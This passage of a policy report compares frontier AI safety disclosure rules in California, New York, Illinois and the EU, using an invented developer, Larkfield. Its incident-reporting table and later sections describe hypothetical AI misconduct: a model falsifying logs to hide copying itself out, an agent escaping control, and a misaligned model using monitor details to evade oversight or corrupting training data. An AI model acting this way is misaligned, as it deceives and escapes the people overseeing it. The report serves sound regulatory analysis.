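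In a letter that Fortune (2025) covered in August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the British government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

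Google had also said that it finished its own safety tests before the release. If so, it could have published the results on the first day. The White House's summary of the 2023 promises sets no deadline for a report, which made publication easy to postpone. SB 53 now requires the report at or before release.

xAI's record was worse. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft safety framework had included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer included them. This sequence does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. It does mean that nobody could use the final framework to argue that the model had crossed them.

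### Anthropic drops a pledge and publishes more

Anthropic published the first frontier AI framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers generally took this as a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

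Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned many of the stricter safeguards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not promise to follow alone. It now commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it also commits to waiting until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

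Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The company also thought that it could not achieve the strongest security measures without help from governments, which had become less interested in regulating AI. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, though it said that this situation had not yet arisen.

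At the same time, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it will publish a risk report that covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. This is more than California makes public, since summaries of internal-use risk under SB 53 go only to state officials. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

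Outside checks remain limited. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report only if the report is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions and it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request reviews.

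Disclosure can therefore grow while commitments weaken, and weaker commitments arguably make disclosure more honest. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Similarly, firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model test less if bad results will hurt them. Without automatic consequences, Anthropic can more easily admit that a model is dangerous.

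Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, also note that the old pledge was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that it had been easy to think the pledge was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions.

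This is still a loss, because stopping work on a model that is too dangerous sends a much stronger signal than publishing a worrying report and carrying on. A pledge also gives outsiders something to measure a report against. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. It could identify such a small breach because the rule was exact. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. Under the new policy, a risk report may reveal a serious danger without showing that the company broke a promise, so the exchange is worthwhile only if regulators, customers or the public respond to the reports.

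### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Imitation explains part of the pattern. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but 11 other companies did eventually follow it. Wan and colleagues also found that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all landed in the middle of the index. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. The companies seem to share a standard of acceptable disclosure rather than compete to disclose the most.

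Companies also copy each other's safety documents more readily than each other's restraint. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so that one company's weaker safeguards can justify another's. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge. Publishing a risk report hurts a company's business far less than delaying a model while competitors release theirs, which helps explain why Anthropic could expand its risk reporting while abandoning its commitment to delay. Pressure to release quickly may also have contributed to Google's late model card, since Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared around the same time as a popular new image feature in ChatGPT. But this evidence is only circumstantial, and Google gave a different explanation.

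There is better evidence that business customers encourage disclosure, though perhaps not about safety. The three most transparent companies in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on another company's model has good reason to ask about the model's data and reliability. But the sample is small, and the index mostly covers matters other than catastrophic risk, so it does not show that customers will pay for safety measures that protect other people.

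The case for staff and investors is weaker. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Anthropic gives most of its employees the unredacted risk reports, so staff could object if the public version were misleading. This may help keep the reports honest, but nobody has yet measured the effect. Stelling and colleagues offer only the argument that investors could use such assessments to judge their exposure to AI risks.

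Direct requests had a clearer effect. In 2024 companies revealed new facts because researchers asked them for a report, named those that took part and published the scores. But Anthropic and Mistral, which both sent reports that year, did not send one in 2025.

The evidence on whether companies disclose more when they expect regulation is mixed. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher in the 2025 index than those that did not, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. However, companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. Average transparency also fell in the year when the EU's duties took effect and California passed SB 53, which counts against the idea that approaching regulation makes companies more open in general. The prospect of a law may instead lead them to prepare the particular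 documents it requires. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later, it described that policy as voluntary and left the legal requirements to separate documents.

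## What do the laws now in force require?

By early December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were in force for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages from the same day. The three state laws share most of their wording, so this section describes SB 53 in detail and then covers what the other two change. The European law differs in that officials receive much more information than the public does.

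Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company in San Francisco, had revenue of $800 million in 2025 and is training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under SB 53, it is a large frontier developer for all of 2026, because that status depends on revenue in the previous calendar year. If it had earned only $400 million in 2025, it would have been an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2026, however fast it grew. It would then have had to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have needed a framework.

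### January to July: the published documents

Larkfield must have a frontier AI framework on its website from the start of the year, since the Act allows no period of grace. The text of the Act in AGORA lists ten matters that the framework must cover. Five concern the risks themselves:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, and how the company tests for them
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches a threshold
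- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- the risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight

The other five concern the organisation: which national, international and industry standards it follows, when it updates the framework, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and which internal arrangements ensure all this happens.

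The framework has to describe how Larkfield "approaches" each of these matters. On a literal reading, the company could meet the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it uses none. But any promise it makes is binding. If Larkfield writes that it will test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, skipping the test breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

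In February Larkfield finishes training the model and gives a university laboratory access to it for testing. Larkfield's engineers also start using the model to write code. Neither step counts as deployment, which the Act defines as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Larkfield therefore does not yet have to disclose anything about the model to the public.

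By the end of March, Larkfield must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, without the office's agreement. Larkfield's framework slightly narrows the gap that Arnold and Llerena saw in this duty, because the framework must explain how the company assesses internal risks. A company that has promised such assessments in its framework cannot avoid the quarterly summary by failing to carry them out.

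Larkfield releases the model in April and must publish its transparency report no later than the release. The report must give the model's release date, uses, risk summaries, supported languages and kinds of output, as well as the company's web address and a way to contact it. As a large developer, Larkfield must also summarize the other steps it took under its framework. The Act does not require it to publish the tests or enough detail for others to repeat them.

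In June Larkfield trains the model further to improve its performance in chemistry. The company needs a new transparency report only if the model is now "substantially modified". Larkfield sets the test for that itself and must explain it in its framework.

In July Larkfield decides that one of its danger thresholds is too strict and raises it. This is a material change, so the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the Act does not require it to publish before it starts using the new version. If Larkfield raises the threshold on 1 July and releases another model on 10 July, it can apparently wait until 31 July to publish the framework it used to approve that release. The transparency report for that model is still due on 10 July, however, and an attentive reader might notice the change there.

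Larkfield may redact these documents without prior approval to protect secrets or safety. The company keeps the full text and does not have to send it to the state. If the attorney general suspected that a redaction hid a violation, he would have to obtain the original, presumably through an investigation or a lawsuit.

### September: an incident

Most of the hard questions in SB 53 concern incident reporting. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and small differences in the facts decide whether Larkfield has to report. The examples below apply the Act's wording, which no court has yet interpreted, to invented cases.

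| Words of the Act | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury" | A thief uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and causes $2 billion in damage | The same attack causes $50 million in damage |
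| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | An agent escapes, interferes with traffic signals and causes a crash in which a driver is injured | An agent escapes and steals another company's data |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | During ordinary work, the model falsifies its logs to hide that it is copying itself to outside computers | The model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception |

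The deception clause is the only one that does not require harm, but the model must have acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Lying about having finished a routine task would not meet that condition, but falsifying logs to hide a small breach of the rules might. Larkfield would be the first to decide whether it did.

Suppose Larkfield discovers the falsified logs on 3 September and concludes that it must report them. The 15-day limit gives it until 18 September to notify the Office of Emergency Services, unless the 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies. It may amend its report when it learns more, but the Act does not require it to. The state could therefore receive a few sentences about the incident in September and nothing further unless an official asks.

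Only the developer is required to report, but anyone may use the same reporting system. A victim, a customer or an outside researcher could send the office a report on Larkfield. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### October to December: whistleblowers, statements and penalties

In October an engineer on Larkfield's safety team comes to believe that managers skipped a test the framework required. SB 53 protects her if she tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not if she goes to a journalist. She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

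These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In deciding who qualifies, the Act uses a slightly wider definition of an incident than it does for Larkfield's reporting duties. The wider definition includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage, and it applies to any foundation model. A salesperson who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

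Larkfield must also give these employees a way to report anonymously. It must send the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in a report. If Larkfield fires the engineer and she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. Larkfield must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. The court may grant temporary relief during the case and award her legal fees if she wins.

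In November Larkfield's chief executive tells an interviewer that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, although the company's tests suggested that it could. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk extends beyond the documents the Act requires, so it appears to cover the interview. The exception for good-faith statements would apply only if his statement was reasonable in the circumstances. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own frameworks.

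Larkfield can also be penalized for breaking its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, or 0.125 percent of Larkfield's 2025 revenue. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a report that is 30 days late is one violation or 30.

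SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. The attorney general might be able to use other California laws against it, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The gap is still odd, because smaller companies may have fewer safety staff and get less outside attention.

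The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and it bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic.

### What New York changes

Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement repealed the original article before it took effect. Its definitions and its rules on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and false statements follow SB 53 almost word for word. If Larkfield's models operate even partly in New York, it can largely reuse the documents it wrote for California.

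The most important change is to incident reporting. Under the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Larkfield must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which a developer could argue happens only when its investigation is complete. New York's wording makes that argument harder. If Larkfield found the suspicious logs on a Monday morning and had enough facts for a reasonable belief by noon on Tuesday, its report would be due by noon on Friday. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

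New York also introduces a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else.

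The rule resembles a licence but is much weaker, because the Act does not let officials reject a complete statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. Unlike California, the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will at least know which developers accept that the law covers them.

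A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run the system. It has more discretion than its Californian counterpart. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit its summaries of internal-use risk on a schedule other than quarterly. The office can also write regulations and consider further reporting duties, such as requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or to send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. New York could therefore tighten its rules without a new statute, although any such regulation might face a legal challenge.

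Penalties under New York's RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, they apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general law. The act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

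The text also appears to contain a drafting error. It protects reports on internal use from public-records requests if companies file them under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, but a journalist could test this by requesting the reports.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law's main innovation is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. Otherwise, it combines New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and penalties with whistleblower rules close to California's. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

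The duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* start on different dates. The enrolled text requires large developers to register from 1 January 2027 and to renew their statements every year. The framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028, but a company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The text sets no separate date for transparency reports, incident reports or whistleblower protection. These duties presumably begin on 1 January 2027, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives as the general effective date.

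Each year Larkfield must hire an outside firm that has experience with experts in frontier model safety to carry out the audit. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Larkfield pays for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, Larkfield may restrict copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

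The auditor then writes a report on whether Larkfield has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The report must describe any material departures from the rules, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

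An auditor checks whether Larkfield did what it promised, not whether its models are safe, so the company can pass by following a framework that sets a dangerously high threshold. The audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section, though an auditor could check whether Larkfield followed the incident procedures in its framework. The state receives only the redacted report. Officials can ask for access, but the Act still allows Larkfield to withhold the redacted parts. A private auditor may therefore know more about the company than either of the public bodies that enforce the law.

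Even so, the audit adds a check that SB 53 lacks. Under SB 53, officials usually depend on the developer's own account, or on an employee who comes forward, to learn whether a promised test was run. In Illinois, a specialist must review the records every year and sign the result. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

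Illinois made two smaller changes. Large developers must make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that they are easier to check and compare. The state also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee, whatever their job, who reports a violation of the Act in good faith.

Lawyers disagree on how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The texts mostly support the second view. Larkfield can use the same definitions, framework and transparency report in all three states. It has to track different incident deadlines and filing dates, but reporting every incident to all three states within 72 hours will meet each general deadline.

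All three laws also allow for a federal substitute. California and New York let their officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, but breaking it also breaks the state law. New York also requires a copy of every federal report. In Illinois, a federal rule can replace all the duties in the Act, but only if it also requires equivalent independent audits. A weak federal reporting rule could not replace the requirements in any of the three states unless Congress displaced the state laws.

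### California's two laws on auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both dated 9 September 2026, regulate auditors rather than developers. The enacted text of SB 813 gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, not to a new state commission as the summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes.

By 1 January 2028 that agency must decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", meaning one with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must consider the auditor's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An organization may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on its findings. The agency must also establish procedures for suspending organizations for reasons such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity, and convene working groups that include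 safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each designated organization will report annually on its standards, methods and relevant funding sources.

Hiring such an organization does not protect Larkfield from liability. If someone sues the company over harm from a model, an audit under these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Larkfield still has some reason to obtain a good audit, because a court may consider it.

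AB 1405 is closer to the rules for a licensed profession. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI developer needs to comply with state law. An audit that Larkfield commissioned to check its compliance with SB 53 would probably count.

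Registered auditors must give the client a signed and dated report. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Certified accountants are exempt from some of these rules if they meet other conditions.

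Illinois will require audits a year before California has to open its register, and California's criteria for specialist auditors are not due until the day the Illinois duty begins. The first auditors will therefore have to work with Illinois's general standard of "demonstrated competence" and whatever methods the industry has developed by then.

### The European design

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is therefore outside SB 53 but presumptively within the European rules if its developer offers it in the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning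 that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. SB 53 mostly requires a company to disclose what it has decided to do about catastrophic risk, while Article 55 itself requires testing and risk reduction. But the article is brief and doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

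The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. When the first signatures became public in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

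If Larkfield signed, it would have to examine four named risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It would also have to look for other risks, define in advance how much risk it accepts, and go ahead with a model only if the risk stayed within that limit. It would normally have to use independent external evaluators. The Code makes an exception if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

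The main documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Larkfield would give the office its full safety framework within five business days of finalising it. It would also have to submit a model report by the time it released a model in the EU. The report would contain its risk assessment, evaluation results, safeguards and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. If Larkfield acted in good faith and provided an interim report first, it could deliver the full report up to 15 business days late.

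The public receives less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. In California, Larkfield must publish the framework itself, with any redactions, but does not have to give officials a fuller version. The AI Office can therefore read the evidence behind a release decision that Californian officials might see only in summary. The European rules may give the public only a summary of the framework, but Europeans can also read the frameworks that companies post online to comply with the American laws.

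The European rules on incidents are also broader. The AI Act counts death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. No threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion applies. The Code gives signatories different deadlines for an initial report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
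- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to health or property

If someone stole Larkfield's weights and nobody was hurt, Larkfield would have to report the theft under the Code but probably not under SB 53. The Code also requires signatories to send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

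Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply with the Act. The Commission issued its first binding requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, such a request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company has to provide and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that refuses or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

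A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3 percent would be $24 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also evaluate a model directly or through experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers make the EU's approach closer to ordinary product regulation than to disclosure alone, though developers still supply most of the evidence.

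### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the nearest equivalent. In force since January 2026, it requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Since 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the authorities, but those rules mainly concern the content the services produce. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no fines.

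### The four main laws compared

The table covers the duties of the largest developers. The European column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice, which binds only companies that chose to sign it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
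| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds; registration covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
| Public | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports and list of registered developers | Framework, transparency reports, list of registered developers, audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary for dealing with risk |
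| Confidential | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower reports and unredacted audit reports | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
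| Other deadlines | Transparency report by release; framework changes within 30 days; internal-use summaries normally every three months | As in California, plus registration every two years | As in California, plus yearly registration and publication of the audit within 30 days of receipt | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold; model report by release, with a possible short delay |
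| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 | No yearly compliance audit; external model evaluations, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

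## What should be published, what told only to officials, and who should check it?

California and the EU divide safety information differently between the public and officials. The right division depends on who can use the information well and who might misuse it. Lawmakers must also decide what developers must disclose about unreleased models, how specific a safety framework has to be, and who checks it.

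### Who can use a dangerous result?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, finds that its new model may help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers could check whether the company's test was sound. A business customer could keep the model away from its laboratory software, and an insurer could raise Larkfield's premium. Officials could warn the companies that sell made-to-order DNA. These readers need different amounts of detail. The insurer needs to know how large the risk is, but not which step in making a virus the model explained best.

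Rivals and attackers can read a public report too. A rival may copy a good safeguard, which helps everyone, or it may speed up its own research because it thinks it is falling behind. An attacker learns which model is worth stealing and perhaps how to get past its filters. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could also use details of a monitoring system to evade it.

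Publication does the most harm when it reveals a method. A developer can warn that its model gives substantial help with biological weapons without publishing the prompts and answers behind that finding, which may amount to instructions. How long information stays sensitive also varies. Plans for a new model matter to competitors until its release, a trick that defeats a filter is dangerous until the company fixes the filter, and instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous indefinitely. Many redactions could therefore have an expiry date. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to the public ones, then publish those facts after a short delay.

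### Sorting a biological-risk evaluation

Larkfield recruits 80 volunteers without biology training and gives them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a weapon. Half can use the model with its safety filters off, and the other half can use only a search engine. In the first group, 14 of 40 (35 percent) succeed, compared with 8 of 40 (20 percent) in the second. The difference of 15 percentage points is below the 20 points that Larkfield's framework treats as dangerous. The company then turns the filters on and pays specialists to get round them, which they do in 3 of 200 attempts.

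With such small groups, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from minus 4 to plus 34 points. Larkfield could truthfully write that it found no statistically significant effect and that the result was below its threshold. But a reader who knew the group sizes would see that the test could not rule out an effect far above the threshold. The group sizes would not help an attacker, so Larkfield has no good reason to withhold them.

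| Part of the evaluation | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, group sizes, success rates and margin of error | Published | Readers can judge the conclusion without learning a method |
| Release decision, its reasons and any objections from outside evaluators | Published | Readers can see who accepted the risk |
| Description of the task | Redacted: the type of skill stays, the organism and the steps go | The details could guide an attacker |
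| Description of the filters | Redacted: their purpose and failure rate stay, their design goes | The design could show how to evade them |
| Test questions and the model's answers | Confidential | They could instruct an attacker, and future models might learn the answers in training |
| Prompts that defeated the filters | Confidential | They work until Larkfield fixes the filters, and perhaps on other companies' models afterwards |
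| Plans for the next model | Confidential | They are trade secrets and tell the public little about this model's risk |

The filters' failure rate is the hardest item to classify as public or for officials only. At a rate of 1.5 percent, someone who tried 200 times would have a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, if every attempt had the same chance of success. Attackers could learn from a published rate that repeated attempts are likely to work, but a determined attacker would discover that anyway. Customers might take "98.5 percent blocked" as a sign of safety. The case for publishing the rate, with an explanation of how repeated attempts raise the risk, is therefore stronger than the case for telling only officials.

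Confidential treatment is useful only if someone outside the company reads the material. The EU's AI Office would receive it automatically, but Californian officials would have to seek it. Unlike the public, an auditor who could read both the redacted and full versions could tell whether a redaction protects sensitive information or hides something embarrassing to the company.

Confidentiality can also make companies more candid. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less averse to scrutiny if outside reviewers agree to keep their findings private. The public then has to trust that the reviewers, or the officials who receive the findings, will act on them.

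### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires summaries of internal-use risk, and the European Code calls on developers to describe how they use their models internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what information companies should give. Their proposal covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems. It includes models the company also sells if staff use them for such work, although most earlier definitions would exclude them. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, put weaknesses into code or corrupt its successor's training data.

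| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of coding and AI research; share of internal computing | Outsiders can notice sudden jumps and see how fast AI research is becoming automated | Rivals learn the company's research strategy and may race to match it |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; how many training changes a human expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how much damage an accident might do | Rivals learn about workflows; light supervision may attract bad publicity |
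| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Outsiders can judge the safeguards and find weaknesses | Attackers may find the same weaknesses |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether internal rules are adequate and who controls the models | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or cite weaker rivals as an excuse |

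For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish a short summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They point out that companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic said its staff had become four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

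If companies will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the worrying behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond; how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones; the safeguards it uses; and the proportion of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. The last is the only number and may be the most revealing. If Larkfield's training process undergoes 10,000 changes a month and experts review 5 percent of them, no expert has checked the other 9,500.

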